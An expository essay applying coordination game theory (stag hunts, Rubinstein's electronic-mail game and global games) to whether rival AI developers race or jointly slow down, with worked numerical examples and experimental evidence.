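# Global games, higher-order doubt and cooperation between AI rivals

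## The race, the cooperative outcome and common knowledge

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its older problems is that parties who want the same outcome can miss it because none is sure enough of the others to do its own part. Writers on artificial intelligence now worry about a version of this problem. Two AI developers might each be willing to hold back from full-speed development if sure that the other would too. If neither is sure, each has a reason to push ahead that need not involve wanting to win.

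On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace over nine hours that day. Any of them could in theory have slowed down alone. But competition had driven much of the progress, according to Huamani and Chan (2026) in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, so the proposals depended on the companies acting together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that set their development speed from moment to moment. The obstacle in the model is that each firm may expect its rival to press ahead if it slows down. Each lab also has to guess whether its rivals' executives meant what they said.

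The reward for getting this right is "a world of abundance and empowerment", as Amodei writes in an essay quoted in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Abundance here means growth in resources from advanced AI that is large enough to make every party far better off.

### Four payoffs

In the simplest model, each developer can either race, pushing ahead at full speed, or restrain, holding back as the cooperative outcome requires. Both developers choose once, at the same time. There are four possible results, and a letter stands for how much a developer values each one.

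| Developer's own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | R | S |
| Race | T | P |

Suppose first that T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so that racing is better whatever the rival does. If both developers would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race (R greater than P), they are in a prisoner's dilemma: each follows its own interest and both end up with P when they could have had R. Reassurance doesn't help, because a developer certain of its rival's restraint would race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the thinking work people do) assumes this structure, and disputes it because racing also raises risks for the racer.

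Now suppose that R is greater than T, while P is still greater than S and R greater than P. A developer that expects restraint does best to restrain, and one that expects racing does best to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to states and their weapons. Every hunter's first choice is a share of the stag, his second is a rabbit of his own, and his last is to stay at his post while someone else runs off after a rabbit. A hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go for a rabbit, even though they all prefer the stag.

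Changing only the probability of a disaster can turn a contest from the first kind of game into the second. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a two-strategy game in which a safe developer earns 59 against a safe rival and 5.4 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 121.6 or 68 against the same rivals, unless it causes a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the probability of such a disaster is below about 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both to develop unsafely. Above 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both to develop safely. Between those values both outcomes are equilibria, so the developers are in an assurance game. Knowing that AI companies are racing is therefore not enough to tell which game they are in, because that depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

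### How sure a developer must be

The payoffs affect a developer's choice only through two differences. The first, G = R − T, is what it gains by restraining rather than racing when the rival restrains. The second, L = P − S, is what it loses by restraining rather than racing when the rival races. Both are positive in an assurance game.

Let p be the probability that a developer gives to its rival's restraint. Restraining yields pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing yields pT + (1 − p)P. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

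pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive exactly when p is greater than L/(L + G). This threshold is the critical belief. A developer more confident than that in its rival should restrain, and a less confident one should race.

The later models can reuse the following example payoffs. Racing has a payoff of 0 whatever the rival does. Restraining alone gives −6, so L is 6. Mutual restraint gives G, which is either 4 or 9.

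| Developer's own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain, smaller gain | 4 | −6 |
| Restrain, larger gain | 9 | −6 |
| Race | 0 | 0 |

The critical belief is 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6, with the smaller gain and 6/(6 + 9), or 0.4, with the larger gain. The payoff from racing alone is no higher than the payoff from racing against a competitor, which may look odd. This simplification doesn't affect the choice, because adding the same amount to both of a developer's payoffs in one column leaves G and L unchanged.

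The formula also captures the conditions that Jervis argued make cooperation likelier. Cooperation is likelier when the gains from mutual cooperation are larger or the losses from being exploited are smaller, when the gains from exploiting the other side are smaller or the losses from mutual hostility are larger, and when each side has a stronger expectation that the other will cooperate. The payoff changes all raise G or lower L, and so lower the critical belief, while better expectations raise p towards it. Jervis put most weight on the harm from being exploited. A hunter who will starve if he misses tonight's meal is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. In the numerical example, raising L from 6 to 36 while G stays at 9 raises the critical belief from 0.4 to 0.8. Jervis's historical case is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, which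 was in effect a disagreement about L. Advocates of a crash programme thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain, while opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive such a lead.

If a developer has no idea what its rival will do, one convention is to treat the rival's two actions as equally likely. The action that does best on that assumption is called risk dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, racing is risk dominant when L exceeds G. Against such a rival, restraint has an average payoff of −1 when G is 4 and 1.5 when G is 9, while racing has a payoff of 0. Racing is therefore risk dominant in the first case and restraint in the second. Yildiz's lecture slides, *Global Games*, give a finer measure called p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action in it is a best reply whenever that player expects the other to play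 its part with probability at least p. Mutual restraint is 0.6-dominant when G is 4 and 0.4-dominant when G is 9.

### Common knowledge, and why it does not settle the matter

To predict what its rival will do, each developer has to think about what the rival knows and what the rival thinks the developer knows. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows why these layers of knowledge matter. Every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may suppose that she alone knows it. Then one student tells the class that the instructor said he would be late again. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end.

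Philosophers and economists say the fact was mutual knowledge before the remark and common knowledge after it. Knowing the fact is first-order knowledge, and knowing that the other party knows it is second-order knowledge. Beliefs about beliefs are called higher-order beliefs, and they need not amount to knowledge. A developer might be quite certain that a race would be ruinous, and nearly certain that its rival agrees, but have no idea whether the rival knows that the developer thinks so.

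Suppose, to give cooperation its best chance, that the payoffs are common knowledge. Take the smaller gain. If both developers restrain, either would lose 4 by switching alone to racing. If both race, either would lose 6 by switching alone to restraint. So both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by changing course alone, and both are strict, meaning that anyone who does so ends up worse off. (There is a third equilibrium in which each restrains with a probability of exactly 0.6. It is a knife-edge: the slightest rise or fall in confidence tips both developers to one side.)

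Game theorists have devised many tests to rule out implausible equilibria, and van Damme and Carlsson (1993) point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that a strict equilibrium passes all the established ones. One such test is whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes. If a rival that means to restrain races by mistake one time in a hundred, restraining is still far better than racing, and racing is likewise still better against a rival that means to race but restrains by mistake equally rarely.

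Common knowledge of the payoffs therefore does not give the developers common knowledge of what each will do. A developer should show restraint if it expects its rival to do the same. That expectation depends on whether the rival expects restraint from it, which depends on what the rival thinks the developer expects, and so on without end.

Many theorists would answer that the better equilibrium is the obvious one. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling gave the usual reason, that players who know they would talk each other into cooperating can cooperate without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson were not convinced, because the argument nearly assumes that the two players reason as one. They gave the example of a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. The critical belief is 0.9, meaning that you gain on average only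 if the other person is more than 90% likely to accept. They thought many people would hesitate even after talking it over. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the idea of risk dominance, still ranked the equilibrium with higher payoffs above the risk-dominant one, but van Damme and Carlsson report that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification was questionable.

Laboratory evidence favours neither rule outright. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, had students at Brown University play sixteen stag hunts at once, for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. In one game with exactly the same ratio of G to L as the larger-gain example, 74% cooperated in the first round and 80% in the last. In another game close to the smaller-gain example, with a critical belief of about 0.62, cooperation fell from 47% to 20%.

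But when other students played the same two games one at a time, cooperation was higher in both and reached high levels even where the choice equivalent to racing was risk dominant. In eight earlier experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues reanalysed, some sessions where that choice was risk dominant ended with everyone cooperating and others with nobody cooperating. Across designs, people cooperated more when the critical belief was lower. Jagau (2024), in *To Catch a Stag*, found that payoff dominance and risk dominance each have a significant independent effect on choices. These results may not carry over from students playing for thirty-odd dollars to heads of AI companies.

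### Three kinds of doubt

Rivals in AI do not have common knowledge of their payoffs, and their doubts are of three kinds.

The size of the gains is uncertain because nobody knows how much abundance advanced AI will bring or how dangerous a race would be. Each developer has its own forecasters, so a developer that puts G at 9 may worry that its rival's estimate is 4, or below zero, where racing is best whatever anyone else does. This is a global game, in which each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in two-by-two games, players end up at the risk-dominant outcome as their errors shrink towards zero.

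A developer may also doubt what its rival wants. Even when two developers agree on every forecast, one may prefer dominating to sharing, and it will race regardless. With the smaller gain, a developer that puts more than a 0.4 probability on facing such a rival must race too, even if it would fully trust a rival that preferred to share. With the larger gain, the threshold rises to 0.6. Jervis adds that a rival's good intentions may not last, because leaders can change their minds or be replaced, and they cannot bind their successors.

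The last kind of doubt is about what the rival believes of us, and it can do damage even when no one has bad intentions. Suppose developers A and B face the smaller gain, and A is certain that B would like to share abundance. But A thinks it as likely as not that B distrusts A enough to put the chance of A's racing above 0.4. A distrustful B would race, purely in self-defence. So A can put the chance of B's restraint at no more than 0.5, which is below the 0.6 it needs, and A races. With a gain of 9 and the same suspicions, A could still restrain itself if it trusted B to do so when B did not distrust it, since 0.5 is above the 0.4 then needed. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) describes the same worry about nuclear war, where a small initial chance of attack may grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side fears what the other fears. Jervis noticed that voicing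 such suspicions can make things worse, because others then have more reason to fear the person who voiced them.

The dispute is over whether doubts like these can, on their own, make rivals race when both would rather share abundance. One argument, which draws on Ariel Rubinstein's electronic-mail game and on global games, is that they can, even when the doubt is minute or lies many layers deep. The engineer Eric Drexler replies that AI could make the shared gains so large that cooperation becomes attractive even to rivals who trust each other little. A second reply, from game theory, is that cooperation doesn't require certainty at every layer, and that common p-belief, an endless chain of beliefs each held with probability at least p, can be enough. Both replies depend on the critical belief. The lower it is, the more distrust a developer can tolerate and still cooperate, and the less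 confident each belief in the chain has to be.

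## The electronic-mail game and why many confirmations fall short of common knowledge

The electronic-mail game is a proof that, with some payoffs, two developers who would rather share abundance but doubt each other gain nothing by exchanging confirmations, however long they continue, even though each message removes a layer of doubt. In such an exchange, A tells B that it wants to hold back, B confirms that the message arrived, A confirms the confirmation, and so on. The idea behind the game comes from computer science.

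### Two generals and a messenger

In the 1970s, computer scientists wanted machines to coordinate over a line that sometimes dropped messages. For instance, two sites of a database should either both record a transaction or both leave it out. The first published version of the puzzle was about two groups of gangsters. Jim Gray, a database researcher, recast it with two generals in 1978, and Halpern and Moses (1990) retell his version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*.

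Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy waits. They win if both attack at the same time, and a division that attacks alone loses. The generals start without a plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

Suppose the messenger gets through every time. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and it arrives. But A doesn't know that it arrived, and he won't attack until he does. B understands this, so he sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and A will stay in camp if it didn't. So B has to wait for A to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then A has to wait for B again.

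If a plan must guarantee that both generals attack or neither does, no number of delivered messages is enough for a joint attack. With no messages delivered, there can be no joint attack, because B has never heard of the plan. Now suppose that k delivered messages are too few but k + 1 are enough. Whoever sent the last message then attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it didn't. But then k messages were enough after all, which contradicts the assumption.

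Halpern and Moses restate this in terms of knowledge. Each delivered message adds at most one layer. The first lets B know the plan, the second lets A know that B knows it, and so on. Any plan that guaranteed a joint attack would make the attack common knowledge at the moment it began. Halpern and Moses prove that when delivery is never guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge with no messages delivered. The generals therefore never attack.

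No fixed number of layers of knowledge is enough for the generals, but it is for some other problems. Halpern and Moses give the example of two children with mud on their foreheads, each of whom can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that she is. Both say no the first time. Each then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and said yes, so both say yes the second time. Two layers of knowledge about the mud are enough for two muddy children, and k layers are enough for k muddy children.

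One could dismiss this as a result about people who refuse to take risks. The generals insist on certainty, but Halpern and Moses note that it is easy to design a plan under which, if one general attacks, the other very probably does too. AI developers don't need certainty either. In the previous section's examples, a developer only needs to think the chance that its rival will hold back is above 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the case.

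### The electronic-mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) replaces the cautious generals with players who will take any gamble that has a positive expected payoff, and they still fail to cooperate.

The game has two possible states of the world. In the good state, joint restraint pays each player M. In the bad state, it pays nothing. A player who restrains while the other races loses L in either state. In the original the actions are simply A and B; calling them race and restrain gives these payoffs:

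| State and own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Good state, restrain | M | −L |
| Good state, race | 0 | 0 |
| Bad state, restrain | 0 | −L |
| Bad state, race | 0 | M |

The good state is the assurance game of the previous section, with M in place of G. Rubinstein assumes that L is greater than M, so racing is risk dominant in the good state. If M is greater than L, the argument below can break down. In the bad state, the proof needs only that racing is the better choice, so it does not depend on the payoff of M for racing together, which may look odd for an arms race.

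The good state has a probability p of less than one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses p = 0.49, and so does this section. Player A learns the true state, but player B does not. If the state is bad, A's computer sends nothing. If it is good, A's computer sends a message to B's computer, which confirms it. A's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on, all automatically. Each message has the same small probability ε of being lost, so eventually one is lost and the exchange stops. Each player then sees on a screen how many messages its own computer has sent, but can't see the other's screen. Both players then choose, at the same time, whether to race or restrain.

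Take ε = 0.01. The exchange can end in any of these ways, and the list goes on without limit:

| What happened | A's screen | B's screen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is bad, and A's computer sends nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| A's first message goes astray | 1 | 0 | 0.0049 |
| B's first confirmation goes astray | 1 | 1 | 0.00485 |
| A's second message goes astray | 2 | 1 | 0.00480 |
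| B's second confirmation goes astray | 2 | 2 | 0.00475 |

From the third row on, each probability is 0.99 times the one above it. A player can use its screen to narrow the possibilities to two neighbouring rows, but not to one. If A's screen shows 2, for example, B's shows either 1 or 2.

### Why everyone races

Start with A when its screen shows 0. The state is bad, so restraint can earn A nothing and may cost it 6. Racing can't lose. A races. (If A were certain that B would restrain, it would be indifferent. Rubinstein sets that case aside and shows that there is exactly one equilibrium in which A races in the bad state.)

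Now suppose that B's screen shows 0. Either the state is bad (prior probability 0.51), or it is good and A's first message was lost (prior probability 0.0049). B is therefore 99% sure that the state is bad, and it knows that A races in that state. Even if A restrained in the other case, restraint would be worth about −5.9 to B, so B races.

The interesting case is A with a 1 on its screen. A knows that the state is good. It doesn't know whether its message reached B. Either the message went astray, in which case B's screen shows 0, or it arrived and B's confirmation went astray, in which case B's screen shows 1. The probability z that A's own message was the one to go astray is

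z = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

which is just over one half for any positive ε. Here it is 1/1.99, or about 0.503. A has already worked out that B races if its screen shows 0. Suppose, to be generous, that B would restrain if its screen showed 1. Then restraint is worth at most

0.4975 × 4 − 0.5025 × 6 ≈ −1.03

to A, and racing is worth 0. So A races, although it knows that cooperation would be good for both.

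Every later step has the same form. When B's screen shows 1, A's shows 1 if B's confirmation was lost and 2 if it arrived. The odds are the same as before, and A already races at 1, so B races too. Then A races at 2, then B at 2. By induction, both race at every number their screens could show. The argument requires only that L is greater than M and z is greater than one half, because restraint is worth at most (1 − z)M − zL, which is then negative.

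Game theorists call this contagion. Only A in the bad state has a direct reason to race, and everyone else races because the neighbour on one side might race.

### Why a better line doesn't help

If A sends a message and gets no reply, A should think it about as likely as not that the message was lost, even though 99 messages in 100 get through. Imagine 10,000 occasions on which A sends a message. On 100 of them, the message is lost and there is no reply. On the other 9,900, it arrives and B's computer replies, but 99 of those replies are lost. So A gets no reply on 199 occasions, and on 100 of these B never got the message.

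Making the line more reliable makes both explanations rarer in nearly the same proportion, so their relative odds hardly change. If one message in a million is lost, z is 0.50000025 and restraint is worth at most −1.0000025 instead of −1.03. No improvement to the line can raise that value above −1.

A better line does lengthen the exchange. In the good state, an average of 99 messages arrive before one fails when ε is 0.01, and an average of 999,999 when ε is one in a million. Each player therefore learns a great deal about what the other knows. When A's screen shows 17, A knows that B knows that A knows, and so on, that the state is good, with "knows" appearing 33 times. When the screen shows 1,000, the word can appear 1,999 times. Rubinstein's point is that a large but finite number of such statements still leaves the players in a very different position from common knowledge.

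By Halpern and Moses's test, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation that can be reached by a chain of steps, where each step leads to a situation that one of the players can't rule out. When A's screen shows 17, A can't rule out that B's shows 16. If it did, B couldn't rule out that A's shows 16, and in that case A couldn't rule out that B's shows 15. After 34 steps, the chain reaches the bad state, where A races. A longer exchange makes the chain longer, but it still reaches the bad state.

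A, with a 17 on its screen, is certain that the state is good. The bad state, 34 steps away, still matters because A's choice depends on what B would do at 16, which depends on what A would do at 16, and so on down. Suppose the players agree beforehand to restrain only at 17 or above. If A's screen shows exactly 17, the chance that B's shows 16, and that B will therefore race, is just over one half, so A does better to race. Since A now races at 17, B does better to race at 17 too. Any other cut-off fails for the same reason.

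If the state were common knowledge, the players would race in the bad state and restrain in the good one, and each would always get M, which is 4. With the messages, they race in both states, so each gets M in the bad state and nothing in the good one, an average of (1 − p)M, or 2.04. With no messages, B would know only that the state was probably bad and would race, and so would A, so the average would again be 2.04. The messages therefore add nothing to the average payoff, and any ε above zero, however small, lowers it from 4 to 2.04.

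Rubinstein's assumption about p matters for this comparison. If the good state had a probability of 0.9, players without the computers could cooperate, because the odds alone would lead B to restrain. Adding the computers would prevent this cooperation. B would know that a good state normally produces a message, so a blank screen would make B about 92% sure that the state was bad, and the induction would start as before. De Jaegher (2008), in *"Need to Know" Versus "Spread the Word"*, concludes more generally that the two players do better when there is a limit to how far they can check each other's information. For example, if A's computer could send one message and B's could not reply, A would be 99% sure that the message had arrived, and both could restrain.

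### What to do at 17

Rubinstein called his own example paradoxical. He asked what a player should do if the number on the screen were 17, and he found it hard to believe that the player would race. He grouped the example with other games in which backward reasoning leads to conclusions that few people would act on, such as a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. He suspected that intuition conflicts with the theory in these games because people don't reason by mathematical induction.

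His discomfort is about whether the proof, which is correct, predicts what anyone will do. In *Coordination, communication, and common knowledge*, a retrospective on the game, Morris accepts that such puzzles can seem distant from practical concerns, but argues that they help us interpret evidence on how people coordinate under uncertainty and understand what communication does for them.

Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the result survives more realistic timing than the original game's, in which the computers may exchange any number of messages but must finish before the players choose. Halpern and Moses had already shown that uncertain timing can prevent common knowledge even when every message arrives. Suppose that a message takes either no time or exactly one second, that both sides know this, and that the message has no timestamp. The sender must wait one second to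 be sure that the recipient has it. The recipient may have received it instantly, so it must wait one second after the message arrives to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further round of this reasoning takes another second, so common knowledge is never reached. With a shared clock and a timestamp on the message, the problem disappears, because both sides can identify one moment at which everyone knows.

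Morris also extended the result to more than two players who meet openly but never all in one room. Three AI labs that negotiated only in pairs would be an example. Each meeting can make something common knowledge among those present, but the absent lab still has to learn about it, and then the others have to learn that it knows.

Larger groups don't always fail, though. De Jaegher finds that the electronic-mail game has a great many equilibria with several players, but only one with two. Rubinstein's conclusion carries over if the players settle on an inefficient equilibrium, in which they won't act until a particular network of messages is in place. In *Three is a crowd*, De Jaegher and Rosenkranz describe how players can lock each other into demanding many confirmations before they act, because each expects the others to insist on another round. Failure is therefore one of several possible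 outcomes in this game for the dozen or so organisations that might have to agree on a slower pace of AI development.

### Two AI labs confirming to each other

Suppose an auditor trusted by two AI labs speaks to both, then tells lab A in confidence that each would rather share abundance than dominate. Lab A's office passes this on to lab B, lab B's office confirms, and the two offices keep confirming each other's messages. Each message has a 1% chance of never reaching the people who decide. The payoffs are the ones with the smaller gain, where G is 4 and L is 6.

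After a long exchange, both labs know that the other wants to share, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. If they reason as the players in the game do, they still race and get nothing instead of 4 each. Neither lab wishes the other harm or doubts how large the gains from sharing would be. Of the three kinds of doubt from the previous section, only doubt about what the rival believes remains, and it is enough to keep them racing. This should trouble people who think that the AI race would end if the labs understood each other better.

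But the game is unrealistic in several ways. One is that its messages are automatic, so a missing reply can only be an accident. A real lab that doesn't reply may have changed its mind, or it may think the matter is settled. Suppose a reply is three times as likely to go missing as the message it answers, because people stop confirming things that seem obvious. A lab that hears nothing should then put the chance that its own message was lost at only about 0.25. That is below the 0.4 at which racing becomes the better choice, and one step like this can be enough to stop the induction.

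Letting players choose their messages can also make things worse, because they can lie. The computers in the game send a message only if the state is good, but a lab that wanted to dominate could send the same friendly words as a lab that didn't. It is less clear that the result holds when players decide for themselves whether to communicate than it is for the other extensions. In the first working-paper version of *Faulty Communication*, Morris claimed that it did, but by the August 2001 revision claimed only that it may.

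The analogy is also strained because the game has a single fact to confirm, which one player knows for certain from the start. In the AI case there are at least two facts, one about each lab's preferences, and each lab knows only its own. No auditor can be sure of the other lab's preferences, since the people in charge there may not know how they would act if they came close to a decisive lead. These facts are matters of degree, since a lab may value abundance a little or a great deal, and may think a race slightly risky or nearly suicidal.

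The bad state, on the other hand, has a close counterpart among AI rivals. The induction must start from a circumstance that the rival can't rule out, in which one side would race whatever it expected the other to do. One such circumstance is that a lab would rather dominate than share.

Lost messages are probably the least realistic part of the story. The heads of the leading AI labs endorsed a slower pace publicly in September 2026, so their rivals had little reason to doubt that the news had arrived. The labs had more reason to wonder how their rivals judged the gains and dangers, because each lab relies on its own evidence, and slightly different evidence leads to slightly different estimates.

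## Global games and how small differences in estimates select the race

In the electronic-mail game, one player knows the truth and the other has to learn it over a faulty line. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied a more ordinary situation, in which no messages are lost but each player has only a good private estimate of the payoffs. Two AI labs are in this position if each estimates the value of cooperation from its own evidence. Carlsson and van Damme proved in 1993 that, in games with two players and two actions each, doubts this small can determine which equilibrium the players reach. When G is 4 and L is 6, that equilibrium is the race.

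### Two estimates of one number

In the stag-hunt version of the model, van Damme and Carlsson suggest treating the number of hares in the forest as the unknown. Each hunter looks around and estimates it, and the more hares he thinks there are, the less reason he has to wait for the stag. For AI labs, a natural unknown is G, the gain from mutual restraint.

Suppose the true gain is equally likely to take any value in a wide range that includes some values below zero. Each lab sees an estimate, x, equal to the true gain plus an error of its own, which is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The lab treats x as its G. L is 6, and a lab that races gets 0. Both labs know how the estimates arise, but neither sees the other's.

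A lab with an estimate of 4 can be sure that the true gain is between 3 and 5, and that its rival's estimate is between 2 and 6. Large gaps between the estimates are less likely than small ones, because they require two large errors in opposite directions. The chance that the rival's estimate is more than t below one's own is

(2 − t)²/8, for t between 0 and 2.

That is one half when t is 0, one eighth when t is 1, and zero when t is 2.

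### How racing spreads

A lab whose estimate is below 0 races because it thinks racing is better than restraint even if its rival holds back. Racing is already the better choice if the rival races. This range of estimates, called the dominance region, is the only one where a lab has a reason to race that doesn't depend on its rival.

Now take a lab with an estimate of 0.5. It would like to cooperate, but there is a 28% chance that its rival's estimate is below 0, in which case the rival races. Even if the rival restrains in every other case, restraint is worth

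0.72 × 0.5 − 0.28 × 6 ≈ −1.33,

so this lab races too. The same calculation comes out negative for every estimate up to about 0.95. At that point the chance of a rival below 0 is about 14%, the expected gain from restraint is 0.82, and the expected loss is also 0.82.

Both labs can work this out, so both know that any lab with an estimate below 0.95 races. When only labs below 0 raced, a lab with an estimate of 1.2 saw an 8% chance that its rival was one of them, and restraint could have been worth 0.62 to it. But it sees a 38% chance that its rival is below 0.95, so restraint is now worth at most −1.57 and it races. The new break-even point is about 1.64, and the next round of reasoning starts from there.

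| Step | Labs below this estimate already race | So labs below this estimate race too | Chance, at the new cutoff, that the rival is below the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.64 | 21% |
| 3 | 1.64 | 2.18 | 27% |
| 4 | 2.18 | 2.62 | 30% |
| 5 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 33% |
| 6 | 2.99 | 3.30 | 36% |
| 7 | 3.30 | 3.58 | 37% |
| 8 | 3.58 | 3.81 | 39% |
| 9 | 3.81 | 4.02 | 40% |

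The percentages rise because a lab with more to gain can tolerate a greater chance of facing a racer. At an estimate of 4, its critical belief is 0.6, so it can tolerate a 40% chance. To reach that chance, the new cutoff has to be close to the old one, so the steps get shorter. The cutoff still keeps rising, to about 5.27 by the twentieth step, and approaches 6 without reaching it.

The argument for racing reaches a lab with an estimate of 4 at the ninth step. The lab knows that the true gain is at least 3 and that its rival's estimate is at least 2, so it knows that neither has a reason of its own to race. But its rival's estimate could be just over 2. A lab with that estimate couldn't rule out a rival with an estimate just over 0, which in turn couldn't rule out a rival with an estimate below 0.

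### Why the limit is 6

Suppose that the spread had stopped at some cutoff k, with every lab below k racing and every lab above it restraining. Consider a lab whose estimate is exactly k. Its error is as likely to be larger than its rival's as smaller, so the rival is equally likely to be above the cutoff or below it. Restraint is therefore worth

½k − ½ × 6,

which is negative for any k below 6. The lab at the cutoff strictly prefers to race, and so do labs a little above it, which means that the spread had not stopped after all. Only at 6 does the lab at the cutoff become indifferent.

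This is the even-odds test for risk dominance. Harsanyi and Selten had to assume some initial uncertainty about the rival, but van Damme and Carlsson derive the even odds from how the estimates arise.

Only a lab exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival equally likely to race or restrain. A lab with an estimate of 4 knows that its rival's estimate is at most 6 and, after following the reasoning to its end, is certain that the rival will race. The rival is equally certain that this lab will race.

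The spread of racing doesn't determine what labs with estimates above 6 do. They can restrain if they expect restraint, but they could also all race, because even an enormous gain from mutual restraint is no use to a lab whose rival is sure to race. To settle their case, a model must also include circumstances in which restraint is best whatever the rival does, so that restraint can spread from there to lower estimates. Van Damme and Carlsson's stag hunt includes such circumstances, and in it the two processes meet at the same point.

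### Better forecasts don't move it

If both labs improve their forecasting tenfold, so that no error is larger than 0.1, a lab with an estimate of 4 knows that its rival's is between 3.8 and 4.2. The spread from the dominance region is slower, with a first step that reaches only about 0.155 instead of 0.95, and it takes about eighty steps instead of nine to pass 4. But a lab at the cutoff still thinks its rival is equally likely to be on either side, so the limit is still 6. Van Damme and Carlsson thought it remarkable that the size of the errors makes no difference, even when they are infinitesimal.

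(There is a small complication. A rival that restrains probably has a high estimate, which is good news about the true gain. A lab that takes this into account would stop at about 5.67 with errors of up to 1, and at about 5.97 with errors of up to 0.1, so the correction vanishes as the errors do.)

With no error, the payoffs are common knowledge, and mutual restraint at 4 is an equilibrium again. The outcome therefore jumps when the error goes from tiny to zero, just as it does in the electronic-mail game when the line goes from almost perfect to perfect, and for the same reason. If the errors are at most 0.1, a lab with an estimate of 4.05 knows that the true gain is at least 3.95. It knows that its rival knows the gain is at least 3.75, and that its rival knows the lab knows the gain is at least 3.55. Each layer subtracts another 0.2. At the twenty-first layer the lower bound falls below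 zero, so it isn't common knowledge even that the gain is positive.

### The theorem

Van Damme and Carlsson's result covers much more than errors spread evenly over an interval. Yildiz states it for two players with two actions each, on these conditions:

- The payoffs depend on an unknown state, which may be one number or several. They are continuously differentiable functions of the state, with bounded derivatives.
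- The players share a prior probability density over the state, which is strictly positive, continuously differentiable and bounded.
- Each player observes the state plus σ times an error. The two errors are bounded, independent of the state, and have a continuous density.

Racing is the only rationalizable action for a player who observes a state x if σ is small enough and some continuous curve of possible states through x meets three conditions. Mutual racing is a strict equilibrium at every point on the curve, racing is risk dominant wherever mutual restraint is also a strict equilibrium, and racing is dominant at some point on the curve. An action is rationalizable if it survives the kind of elimination worked through above, in which players keep discarding choices that can't be best given what the other might still do.

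In the example, the curve is the range of gains from just below 0 up to 4. Racing is dominant at the bottom of this range and risk dominant throughout the rest, so the theorem applies. The same is true for any gain below 6. A gain of 9 does not meet the conditions, because restraint is risk dominant there.

The theorem also covers labs with different payoffs. Racing is then risk dominant when the labs' critical beliefs add up to more than 1. Suppose the true gains from cooperation are 9 for lab A and 3 for lab B, and L is 6 for each. A's critical belief is 0.4 and B's is 0.67, which add up to 1.07, so both race. A races because B has less to gain from cooperation. If B's gain were also 9, the critical beliefs would add up to 0.8 and both labs would cooperate.

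The lecture slides *Global Games* (Oyama, 2024) show where the sum comes from. At its cutoff, lab A thinks B will restrain if the gap between their errors falls on one side of a certain value, and at its own cutoff, B thinks A will restrain if the gap falls on the other side. The gap must fall on one side or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Each lab is indifferent at its cutoff, so the probability it gives to its rival's restraint equals its critical belief. The cutoffs therefore settle where the critical beliefs add up to 1, and both labs race wherever they add up to more.

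Two of the conditions matter more than they seem to. The prior has to stay fixed while the private errors shrink, and a public forecast that is precise enough compared with the private ones can make both outcomes possible again. The labs also have to be estimating the same thing. Van Damme and Carlsson found that cooperation can survive if each hunter is unsure only whether a hare will pass his own post, and whether one passes is independent from post to post.

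### Why a remote possibility is enough

Neither lab in the example believes that racing is dominant or that the other lab believes it is. The result still depends on the possibility that racing is dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson say that the dominance regions exert a "remote influence" on every case in between, because a player deciding what to do at one estimate must know what others would do at estimates far away.

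The result can hold even when the dominance region is improbable. Suppose that the true gain is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 98, so that it has only a 2% chance of being negative and averages 48. Every step in the table comes out the same, because a lab with an estimate of 0.5 or 2 already knows that the gain is low and needs to consider only nearby values. The rest of the range doesn't affect its reasoning, and neither does the average, which might encourage a lab that hasn't yet seen any evidence.

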